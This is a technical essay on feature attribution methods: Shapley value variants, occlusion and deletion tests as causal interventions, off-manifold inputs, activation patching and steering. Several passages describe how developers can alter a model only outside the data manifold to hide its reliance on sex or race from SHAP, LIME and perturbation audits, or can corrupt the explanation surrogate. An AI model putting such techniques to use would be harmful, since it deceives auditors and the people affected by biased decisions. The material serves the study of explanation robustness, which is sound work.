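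Janzing and colleagues showed that the marginal average is what an intervention on the inputs produces:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})]$$

Setting $X_T$ by hand cuts the link between those inputs and the object's features. The remaining inputs still copy their own features, and no input causes another, so they keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging $f$ over that distribution gives the right-hand side. The argument requires only that the inputs cause the output, which holds for any algorithm, so we don't need to know how the true features affect one another.

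### Credit for an input that the model never uses

Their main example is a model with two binary inputs that ignores one of them: $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Suppose both are 1 in the case to be explained. The average output then depends on which inputs keep their values:

| Inputs kept | Conditional average | Marginal average |
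|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional averaging, $x_2$ adds 0.5 when it comes before $x_1$, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, and adds nothing when it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.25, or in general $x_1/2 - 1/4$, although the model never uses $x_2$. With marginal averaging, $x_2$ adds nothing in either position, so its Shapley value is 0.

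The model $h(x_1,x_2)=x_2$ gives the same output as $f$ on every case in the data. Conditional averaging gives each input 0.25 under either model, so its scores don't show whether a model uses only $x_1$ or only $x_2$. Marginal averaging gives the whole 0.5 to whichever input the model uses, because it runs the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

The dispute had practical consequences because SHAP, a popular package for computing Shapley values, defined its scores by conditional averages but computed marginal averages as an approximation. Other researchers had started modifying the package to estimate the conditional averages more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal averages were already the right quantity.

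Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, found the same error in a linear model whose inputs are correlated but not identical. Let $f=\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

If $\beta_1=0$, the model doesn't use $x_1$, but $\phi_1$ is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\rho=0.8$, $\beta_2=1$ and both inputs at 1, the unused input gets 0.4 and the used one gets 0.6. Rozenfeld traced this to imaginary causal arrows between the inputs. Conditioning on $x_1$ shifts the distribution of $x_2$ as if $x_1$ caused $x_2$, and conditioning on $x_2$ shifts the distribution of $x_1$ as if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. The conditional Shapley value is the average of the values under these two opposite causal assumptions.

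An attribution map is supposed to show what the network's output depends on, and for that purpose Rozenfeld and Janzing et al. are right to prefer the marginal average. But Rozenfeld's conclusion that conditional averaging is fundamentally flawed is too strong as a general claim, because a conditional average correctly gives the output to expect when only some of the inputs are available. In the first example, someone who knows that $x_2=1$ should expect an output of 1.

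Marginal averaging can force a model to extrapolate to inputs that don't occur in reality. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Varying the two independently creates licensed drivers under 16. Rozenfeld calls this a practical problem that better data or models can reduce, but critics of off-manifold inputs consider it more serious.

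A deletion test sets every pixel to a definite value and runs the network once, without averaging, so the replacement values determine whether the test is marginal or conditional. Filling the deleted region with the same region of a random photograph is a marginal replacement. Filling it with whatever best fits the surroundings is close to a conditional one. In the example where $f=x_1$ and both inputs are 1, a conditional fill would infer from $x_2$ that the deleted $x_1$ was 1 and restore it. The output would not change, so $x_1$ would score zero even though it is the only input the model uses.

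### Four conditions on an intervention

So far "intervention" has meant overwriting a value, but an experimenter can overwrite one thing and disturb something else in the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a drug that has no effect on recovery although the act of giving it helps patients through a placebo effect. Patients who take the drug recover more often, yet the drug is not the cause. To exclude such cases, the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock put four conditions on an intervention $I$ that changes $X$ in order to find its effect on $Y$:

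1. $I$ alone determines the value of $X$ and overrides its usual causes.
2. $I$ has no effect on $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
3. Nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
4. $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except for those on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

Let $X$ be the values of the pixels in a region $R$, let $Y$ be the logit, and let $I$ be the line of code that pastes in a grey square. The code overrides whatever the camera recorded, so it meets condition 1. The network receives only the array of pixel values, so the square can affect the logit only through the pixels in $R$, and the other pixels keep their values. This satisfies conditions 2 and 4, provided the code pastes the square after preprocessing. If a later step adjusts the contrast of the whole picture, the square will also change the values the network receives for pixels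 outside $R$.

Condition 3 needs care in a deletion test, because the attribution map determines where the square goes and the map depends on the whole picture. If a researcher compared different pictures with squares in different places, the content of the pictures could affect both the placement and the output. Comparing each picture with an altered copy of itself avoids this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also defines the size of a causal effect as the difference in $Y$ between setting $X$ to one value and setting it to another, with the background circumstances fixed. The occlusion drop $a_R(x)$ is this difference when the two values are the original pixels and their replacement, and the background is the rest of the picture. A drop of zero therefore means only that this particular replacement did not change $Y$ with the rest of this picture held fixed.

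A region can matter and still score zero. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that outputs 1 if $x_1-x_2>1$ and 0 otherwise. The inputs are all 1 and the replacement value is 0. No mixture of ones and zeros makes the difference greater than 1, so every perturbation leaves the output at 0 and $x_1$ looks as irrelevant as an input the model ignores. Replacing $x_2$ with −1 instead would change the output. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a gene whose backup switches on when the first gene fails. A geneticist who disables only the first gene sees no change, and so has to disable the backup before varying the first, which is also the procedure needed for the two goldfish.

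The common complaint that no camera would produce a photograph with a grey square in it doesn't by itself disqualify occlusion as an intervention. The Encyclopedia discusses aiming similar case, the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. A clean intervention there may be physically impossible, because any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides in other ways. Woodward argues that the claim is still meaningful because Newtonian theory determines what would happen. A network is an easier case because the experimenter can make the change and record the output. It is a separate question whether we can learn much from that output about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

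### Grey pixels and missing dogs

Most people want to know what happens when the evidence of the dog is removed, rather than how the network responds to grey pixels, so the variable $X$ is "the picture shows a dog's face". A grey square changes that variable, but it also adds four straight edges, a patch of uniform colour and a square shape. If the network responds to any of these, the square affects the logit by a route that does not go through $X$, which violates condition 2 in the same way as the placebo effect.

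A researcher could estimate the effect of the square itself by pasting the same square over some grass, then subtract the drop it causes there from the original drop. The correction would be rough, because the square's edges may have a different effect next to a dog's ear than in a lawn, and the grass may itself be evidence for the class. *OCCAM* (2026) removes whole objects by inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, and measures the drop in the predicted class's logit. It separately checks whether visual artefacts from the inpainting, rather than the loss of the object, caused the drop.

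Even when a replacement adds no artefacts, "no dog" doesn't specify what the pixels should be. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this kind of problem with an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease in the example, and HDL, which prevents it. A doctor can bring the total to "medium" with high LDL and low HDL, which makes the probability of heart disease 0.8, or with low LDL and high HDL, which makes it 0.1. The rate in the whole population, calculated from their probabilities, is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" can greatly raise or lower the risk.

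A clinical trial would produce a single number, and nobody could tell from the data that it depended on how the doctors had changed the total. A deletion test with one replacement has the same weakness. The dog's face could be replaced with a grey square, a painted lawn or a cat, and the logit may fall by a different amount for each.

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a version in which the risk depends only on the total. Both ways of reaching "medium" then give a probability of 0.3, so the instruction has a definite effect. This suggests comparing several replacements when testing an image. If grey, blur and painted grass lower the "Pomeranian" logit by 7, 6.8 and 7.1, a claim about removing the dog's face is reasonably safe, though all three replacements might share a flaw such as a visible border. If they lower it by 7, 2 and 9, the researcher should report the range or limit the claim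 to grey squares.

The researcher should also decide in advance which edits count as removing the dog. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that a causal model can fail to predict interventions correctly under one interpretation of which actions count as which interventions, and succeed under another. A researcher who chose the interpretation after seeing the outputs could dismiss every edit that left the logit high as an incomplete removal.

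### The dispute over attention weights

Language model researchers have had a similar argument about attention, a mechanism that gives each token a weight and uses the weights to combine information from the tokens. People often present these weights as an explanation of the output. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that scrambling the weights sometimes barely changed the output, and Serrano and Smith showed the same for setting more than 90% of them to zero. Both pairs treated their results as evidence against attention as an explanation.

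Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) objected in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that these experiments were not surgical, meaning that they did not keep everything other than the target variable fixed. The attention layer receives its inputs from earlier layers, so in their view the relevant system includes those layers too, and the experiments held only part of it fixed. They concluded that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour.

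Grimsley and colleagues set a stricter standard than the four conditions. They hold that a variable cannot be surgically intervened on if it affects the outcome only through intermediate variables, because holding those fixed would block the effect. But condition 4 explicitly allows those intermediate variables to change. If it didn't, occlusion would not be a valid intervention either, since pixels affect a logit only through the hidden layers. Overwriting the attention weights also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, because they have already run. The 2019 experiments therefore look like valid interventions on attention weights.

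The step from attention weights to words is weak because, by the time the attention layer runs, each word's representation may already contain information about its neighbours. Setting the weight on "dull" to zero therefore doesn't remove "dull" from the computation. Pasting a grey square over the dog doesn't simply remove the dog either, but perturbing the input has the advantage that no earlier layer can have spread the information before the experimenter deletes it.

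### When a model's response indicates a cause in the world

Janzing and colleagues point out that $Y$ in their equations is the output of the algorithm, not a property of the external world, and Chen and colleagues say the same of their own causal model. Causation in the world can even run in the opposite direction from causation in the network, since a dog causes the pixels in its photograph and those pixels cause the network's "dog" logit. Erasing a tumour from a scan changes the model's input and may lower its cancer score, but it has no effect on the patient's disease.

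Sometimes, though, a model's response does correspond to a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out conditions for this. For a binary feature $X_i$, they switch the feature from 0 to 1 in the model, keep the other features at their values $\mathbf{x}'$, and record the change in the predicted probability:

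$$P(y\mid X_i=1,\mathbf{x}')-P(y\mid X_i=0,\mathbf{x}')$$

They then average this change over the dataset. The average is non-zero exactly when $X_i$ is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that all of the following hold:

- The data match the causal structure, so that two variables are independent, given some others, only where the causal graph implies it.
- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly.
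- None of the features is an effect of the outcome.
- The features include every relevant variable.

Their example of a misleading response is a model that predicts more drownings when ice cream sales go up. If hot weather is the direct cause of drownings and the model has temperature as a feature, an exact model will show no effect of ice cream sales at a given temperature. Without that feature, ice cream sales act as a proxy for temperature and the effect is non-zero. Cheng and colleagues accept such proxies as substitutes for the missing cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model has learned something real, but the non-zero effect does not mean that banning ice cream would prevent drownings.

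They regard a causal reading as impossible when a direct cause is missing and no feature is a cause or an effect of it. In simulations with 40 variables and logistic regression, increasing the number of such hidden causes from two to six reduced the model's accuracy from 78.9% to 65.0% and the recovery of true direct causes from 82.9% to 70.4%. With nothing hidden, recovery was mostly between 93% and 99%.

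Those recovery figures support only half of the theorem. Cheng and colleagues' printed formula takes the union of the true causes and the features with a non-zero response, and divides its size by the number of true causes. That ratio can never fall below 100%, so they presumably used the intersection instead. If so, the figures measure the share of true causes the method found, but not how many other features it wrongly flagged.

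A second experiment shows that the feature effects of a highly accurate model can't always be read as causal. Cheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance claims, where the direct causes of the cost were car damage, car value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. The six features with the largest effects in the logistic regression all described damage or theft. In the random forest, a severe accident had the fourth-largest effect, although accidents affect the cost only indirectly in the simulation.

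If the outcome is the breed of the dog in a photograph, the pixels are effects of the outcome and the theorem does not apply. If the outcome is the label a person chose after looking at the photograph, the pixels are among its causes, a case Cheng and colleagues discuss. Even then, the theorem requires the network to match the labelling process exactly, and the network that recognises cars by the road does not. Covering the road lowers its "car" score, but the person who labelled the photograph was looking at the car. Cheng and colleagues would count such a response as a reason to distrust the classifier, and finding such responses is a good use of an occlusion test.

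The example in which $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ fails the first condition. Once one input is known, the other adds nothing to the prediction, even if it is the true cause. Because the two never differ in the dataset, the data cannot show which of them matters in the world. An intervention on the model shows which one the model uses, and training may have produced a model that uses either.

### Explaining a probe and testing the language model

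The question of which system an explanation describes also arises with stand-ins. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) computed attributions for a probe reading GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), then scored them by intervening on GPT-2 Small itself. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of layer 7 into 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given text.
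2. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of a review from these features. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network with 116 of the features as inputs.
3. They computed how much each feature contributed to the probe's output, using SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies a gradient by the input's distance from a baseline.
4. They changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero or adding to it, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

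The autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations perfectly, so passing them through it changes GPT-2's output even if nobody edits a feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore used an unedited pass through the autoencoder as their baseline. This is a proper placebo control because it includes every step of the procedure except the change to the feature.

On the neural-network probe, the three methods agreed fairly well about which features were important, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but they agreed less with the effects measured in GPT-2. For the size of the effect, the correlations were 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for Integrated Gradients and 0.197 for the simpler method, and only the first two remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For the direction of the effect, all three correlations were slightly negative and none was significant. Xie and Al-Moubayed concluded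 that agreement among attribution methods is no evidence that they have found the causally important features.

For the linear probe, the three methods reduce to the same formula and their scores are exact, so any disagreement with GPT-2 can't come from a failure to describe the probe. Yet the scores' correlation with the size of the effects in GPT-2 was only 0.256, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.054. Testing the scores by changing the probe's inputs would not have revealed that they were a poor guide to GPT-2.

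Part of the gap may come from the choice of output. The probe predicts whether a review is positive, while the test measures whether GPT-2 gives "wonderful" a higher probability than "awful" as the next word, and a feature could easily matter for one and not the other. The results also come from one small model, one layer and one task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison on random draws of 20 features, no association remained significant after correction across the draws.

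They also edited sentences so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. In 100 pairs, they either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the attribution scores ranked the changed features above randomly chosen ones. On this test, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

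Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads changes over many features, each too small to detect. It may also matter that they scored attributions on the edited sentence, where the features that responded to the deleted word may be at zero. An attribution method is unlikely to rank an inactive feature highly. In that case, the attributions would be correct for the edited sentence, but the test would be checking them for features of the deleted word.

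## When off-manifold inputs misrepresent the model

Covering the Pomeranian's face with a grey square is a valid intervention on the network, but we may still learn little from the result about the network's behavior on ordinary photographs. Sarpong and Commey argue that the network's output on such a picture is extrapolation, because the network never trained on anything like it. Taken literally, this argument would also apply to test photographs, which the network never trained on either, though nobody considers its outputs on those meaningless. Supporting the objection requires a way to tell which inputs resemble natural ones, and evidence that networks behave differently on the rest.

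### Three meanings of "on-manifold"

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, start from the causes of the data. Suppose a few hidden variables $z_1,\dots,z_d$, such as breed, pose and lighting, generate $n$ pixel values, each with a little noise $\epsilon_i$:

$$x_i = g_i(z_1,\dots,z_d;\epsilon_i)$$

If the noise is small, the data can vary in only $d$ directions, so the pixels obey $n-d$ constraints of the form $\Psi_k(x_1,\dots,x_n)=0$. An input is on-manifold if it satisfies these constraints, meaning some setting of the causes could have produced it.

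A second definition uses probability density. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define a density manifold as all inputs with $p(x)>\epsilon$. They also define a mass manifold by setting the threshold so that the region holds a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9%.

The third definition depends on the model. It uses the distance, at one layer of the network, between the altered picture's activations and the nearest activations recorded from the training examples. The altered picture is on-manifold if that distance is typical of photographs outside the training set.

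This example shows how much the definitions can differ. Two thermometers hang side by side. The true temperature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each thermometer adds an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The readings should be nearly equal because their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A model receives both readings but uses only their average.

| Readings | Gap | Density relative to the densest point | Average, the model's only feature |
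|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0.00035 | 4 |
| (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| (10, −10) | 20 | practically 0 | 0 |

An extraordinarily hot day would produce (4, 4), so that pair is on-manifold if we judge by what could cause it. The gap between the readings in the second pair is more than three times the usual size, but the pair's probability density is over five times that of (4, 4), so any density threshold that counts (4, 4) as on-manifold also counts the second pair. No working pair of thermometers would give (10, −10), but the model's feature takes exactly its most common value there, while its value at (4, 4) is far from its value on almost every training example.

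When there are many features, an input can also have high density and still be unlike real examples. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, density is highest where every feature is 0, but typical examples lie about 32 units from that point. For the same reason, a density estimate could be high for a plain grey image.

### Measuring the distance

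We can't observe the hidden causes or the true density of photographs, so each definition needs an estimate. Frye and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an example to a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Another network predicts those numbers from the visible features alone, which lets the autoencoder fill in the missing features plausibly. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers must then check the extra model too.

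Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, estimate density with a classifier that separates real examples from artificial ones of known density $q(x)$. If the classifier gives $x$ a probability $c$ of being real, then

$$p(x)=q(x)\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For numerical stability they clip $c$ to between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimate can therefore never fall below $q(x)/99$, however bizarre the input.

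For hidden activations, *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses several measures based on nearest neighbours. One fits a flat surface through the neighbours of a natural activation and measures how far the altered activation lies from that surface. Another measures how well a weighted mixture of neighbours can reproduce the altered activation. To compare whole sets of activations, the paper uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other.

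The threshold matters as much as the measure. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for inspecting the models that score chatbot responses, fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations and flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean, adjusted for correlations, and it typically grows with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, natural activations lie about 10 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them.

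### The case for natural inputs

Frye and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from synthetic data. Each of 10,000 examples had 20 features that were noisy copies of a hidden binary variable. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features copied the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every example correctly. Frye and colleagues computed Shapley values to explain why it flagged the outliers.

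The first five features should receive the five largest values. Marginal averaging, which fills in missing features from random examples, got this wrong for a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional averaging, which fills in features that fit the ones it keeps, made far fewer errors.

The detector worked correctly, although its errors have been attributed to uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. Combining features from an example whose hidden variable is 0 with features from one whose hidden variable is 1 creates a real outlier, which the detector flagged. The splicing itself added the property under investigation. Grey squares can also add the property being tested for. ImageNet has a class for window shades, so a classifier that raises that class's probability when a flat rectangle covers the dog isn't malfunctioning.

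They also argue that marginal Shapley values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. If the other features reveal a person's sex, a developer can replace the sex input with a value inferred from them. The new model gives the same outputs on real data but doesn't use the sex column. To approximate this, Frye and colleagues trained a network on 1994 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on any change in output when the sex entry flipped. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data and were equally accurate. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

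The zero score for sex is correct for the second network as a function, because flipping the sex entry no longer changes its output. But it would be a dangerous answer to whether the network treats men and women differently. Conditional averaging answers that question better because it credits a feature for the information it carries, whichever column the network gets it from.

The main objection to conditional averaging, raised by Taufiq and colleagues, is that it credits features the model never uses, as Janzing and colleagues showed with two identical inputs. Another result from Frye and colleagues strengthens this objection. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from whether people had taken ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. The conditional values for the original forest matched the accuracy that each feature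 added across the separate forests. This agreement makes the values useful for learning which drugs predict LSD use, but it also suggests that they mostly describe the data rather than how the original forest works.

Conditional averaging doesn't fully protect against off-manifold behaviour either. Yeh and colleagues point out that the kept features may themselves form a rare combination. Every completion then has low density, so the average depends on the model's outputs in low-density regions. Those completions would still be on-manifold by Frye and colleagues' definition, since the hidden causes could have produced them.

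Yeh and colleagues hid a census model's dependence on sex by altering the model in low-density regions, and the conditional value for sex fell by more than half. In one version of the attack, however, they altered the surrogate network that estimates the conditional average. That version shows that someone can corrupt the explanation tool, not that they can hide the dependence by changing the model.

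### Identical on the data, different elsewhere

Taufiq and colleagues tested the problem on a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two inputs have a correlation of 0.85. They made a second version that adds $5x_2$ to the output, but only outside an estimated region holding 99.9% of the data. Both versions had a test error of 0.

Across 500 examples, interventional attributions, which set the kept inputs by hand, always ranked $x_1$ first for the original model. For the altered model, they ranked $x_2$ first in more than half the examples. An auditor with only the test data could not tell the two models apart, yet would get contradictory explanations.

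Their remedy, ManifoldShap, fills in missing inputs as an intervention would, discards every combination that lands outside a region $\mathcal Z$, and averages over the rest:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in\mathcal Z]$$

ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ first in only about 10% of examples on the altered model and 4% on the original, where the correct figure is 0%. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this error as a loss of causal accuracy. Conditional averaging was wrong in more than 30% of examples on the original model. In theory, the two models should get identical attributions if everything outside the region where they agree is discarded, so the rise from 4% to 10% presumably comes from errors in estimating that region.

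Discarding unnatural inputs becomes more of a problem as the correlation between inputs grows. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the two inputs are always equal, so keeping $x_2=1$ and discarding unnatural pairs leaves only (1, 1). The unused input then gets the same credit as under conditional averaging, because natural pairs can't separate the effects of two inputs that are always equal.

Taufiq and colleagues also tested classifiers that used race on natural inputs and two irrelevant columns on all other inputs. On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, interventional attributions ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, the test favoured ManifoldShap, because the same estimated region determined where the classifier switched columns and which inputs ManifoldShap discarded.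 An auditor would have to guess where a dishonest developer had drawn the boundary.

Changing how a model behaves off the data manifold can mislead perturbation tests. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), models altered this way to fool SHAP and LIME also misled two scores, PGI and PGU. PGI measures how far the prediction moves after perturbing the features an explanation ranks as important, and PGU does the same for the unimportant ones. Deletion tests work on the same principle.

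### Weighting the output by density

Yeh and colleagues look for a position between the two camps. They splice the kept features with a baseline $x'$, as an off-manifold method would, but multiply the model's output by the density of the result:

$$v(S)=f(x_S;x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S;x'_{\bar S})$$

They prove that this is the only value that satisfies a list of axioms, including limited sensitivity to changes in low-density regions. When they hid the census model's dependence on sex, this method's value for sex fell only slightly.

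An attribution computed on the product of the model's output and the data density no longer explains the model. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent standard normal inputs and $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model's output. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets no credit even though it is the only input the model uses.

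A deletion test on images shows the same change in what is being measured. Yeh and colleagues averaged deletion curves over 50 ImageNet pictures for three Shapley methods. The middle column is based on the ordinary output, and the last column is based on the output multiplied by density.

| Method | Deletion score of $f(x)$ (lower is better) | Deletion score of $f(x)\,p(x)$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
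| Fixed baseline | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| Density-weighted | 0.549 | 0.207 |
| Conditional | 0.556 | 0.348 |

Which method scores best depends on the quantity on the vertical axis, and each of the two leading methods does best on the test that matches its own definition. A falling curve in the last column may only mean that the image is becoming less natural.

### Swapping activations inside a network

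Researchers often study a network's internal workings with activation patching, which copies part of the network's hidden activity from one run into another. Grant and colleagues prove that this must sometimes create unnatural activity. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$, with $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ into $(r,0)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2\approx1.41r$ from the centre.

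Their general theorem shows that, for any set of points, every swap stays inside the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. In any set that fails it, at least one swap leaves the set, but a typical swap may not. For example, if two points in the disc both lie within $0.7r$ of the centre, every swap between them stays inside.

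Grant and colleagues also measured the effect for three common techniques, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. All three moved activations further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. They add that this doesn't make the techniques invalid.

Some unnatural changes are harmless because they don't affect the output of later layers. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, so adding $v$ changes nothing downstream. In the thermometer model, adding 10 to one reading and subtracting 10 from the other likewise leaves the average unchanged. Such a change is harmless when the claim is about the layer's output, but not when it is about how each individual weight contributed.

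Other changes activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small circuit with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes to the hidden activity.

| Hidden activity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
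| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B plus the difference, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B plus the difference, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patched scores alone would not distinguish the two cases, since both indicate class A and make the experiment look successful. In the first case, the whole score comes from unit 3, which never fires on natural inputs. In the second, the score comes through unit 1, as it can for a natural A.

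Moving the activity back towards natural examples doesn't fully solve the problem. In this circuit, the point halfway between the two natural A vectors scores 0, so the network would not classify it as A. A measure based on mixtures of natural neighbours would still rate the point as on-manifold, because it is an exact mixture of two of them.

An awakened pathway can also go undetected until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After the patch in the first case, the circuit switches to class C once that number passes 0.75, whereas with natural activity it switches only past 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values would conclude that the patch was safe.

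They have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones. *reward-lens* uses a rule of thumb that counts an unnatural activation as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference. But a large effect may pass through the normal pathway, and a small effect may be the first sign of a dormant pathway.

### What carries over to occlusion

The swapping theorem applies to pixels too. Natural photographs don't include every combination of natural regions, so pasting regions from one photograph into another must sometimes produce an image off the manifold. The theorem concerns swaps between natural images, so it covers replacing a region with a plain grey square only if plain grey pictures count as natural.

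The distinction between harmless and harmful changes also applies to occlusion. If a network converts its input to black and white, a colour change that preserves brightness has no effect on its output, however unnatural the change is. But the edges of a pasted square could activate units that are inactive on ordinary photographs. The context in Grant and colleagues' last example corresponds to the rest of the picture, so a replacement that seems harmless on grass may be harmful on snow.

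Activation patching can produce a hidden state that no input of any kind would produce. Occlusion avoids this because the network computes all its hidden activity from an actual input, so its layers remain consistent with one another. However, occlusion gives the experimenter less control over how the change spreads through the network.

A matched control can help show whether an effect is genuine or an artefact, because distance from normal activations is not enough to tell. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions at a token position of interest in Gemma 3 with the same interventions one position later. The activations moved about equally far from normal at both positions, but the effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly, which general disruption would not explain. The paper's check against the natural range of activations is weaker evidence.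 The altered activations had a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99, but 90% of the natural comparisons fell between 0.997 and 1, so a value just above 0.99 would lie outside that range.

In an occlusion test, a control square on grass would need to move the network's activations as far from natural ones as a square on a face does. Even then, the control could not rule out a pathway that responds only to a square on a face.

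### The right output by another route

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that an intervention can produce the desired answer without recreating the usual internal state. Steering adds a vector to a language model's activations to push it towards an answer. In the two settings they examined, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change and achieved 54% and 82% of the reference effect, while vectors of natural length did very little.

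Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, looked for the same problem in insertion tests and called it pathway rerouting. They built an attribution method, EQO, optimized only for a high insertion score. At each of five visibility levels, from 10% to 90% of the image, EQO optimizes a mask to maximize the target logit, with each smaller visible area nested inside the next. It then averages the masks to produce the attribution map.

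On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO's insertion scores were 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50. The best established methods in the comparison reached 0.487 and 0.566. To find out whether the high scores relied on the features behind the original predictions, Zhang and McMillan used the following measure:

1. Run the network on the untouched photograph and record the probability of its top class.
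2. In the last block of features, set to zero the channel whose removal lowers that probability most. A channel is one of the block's internal feature maps, of which VGG16 has 512 and ResNet50 has 2,048.
3. Repeat step 2 until the probability has fallen to half its original value or less.
4. Run the insertion test once normally, giving area $A$, and once with the chosen channels held at zero, giving area $A_{-S}$.
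5. Compute $\rho=A_{-S}/A$, the share of the insertion score that survives.

For established methods, $\rho$ ranged from about 0.34 to 0.46, while for EQO it was 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50. Removing the same number of channels at random from VGG16 barely lowered the score for any method, so the established methods' scores fell because of which channels were removed.

Some of EQO's surviving score could come from channels that also supported the original prediction but that the search had not reached when it stopped. These channels can account for only a limited part of the score. On 1,000 pictures with VGG16, continuing the search until the probability fell to a quarter lowered EQO's ratio only to 0.726, while the other methods' ratios fell to between 0.209 and 0.279.

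A second test applied EQO to an entirely black image, targeting each of the other 999 classes in turn. It succeeded for 94.7% of them on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the masks must have created the patterns that led to these classifications.

Comparing hidden activations directly was less conclusive. On VGG16, EQO's activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.344 to those of the original image, but the similarity for Integrated Gradients was even lower, at 0.260, although its maps scored poorly on insertion and had a normal $\rho$. An unusual internal state therefore doesn't prove that a map got its score through a different mechanism.

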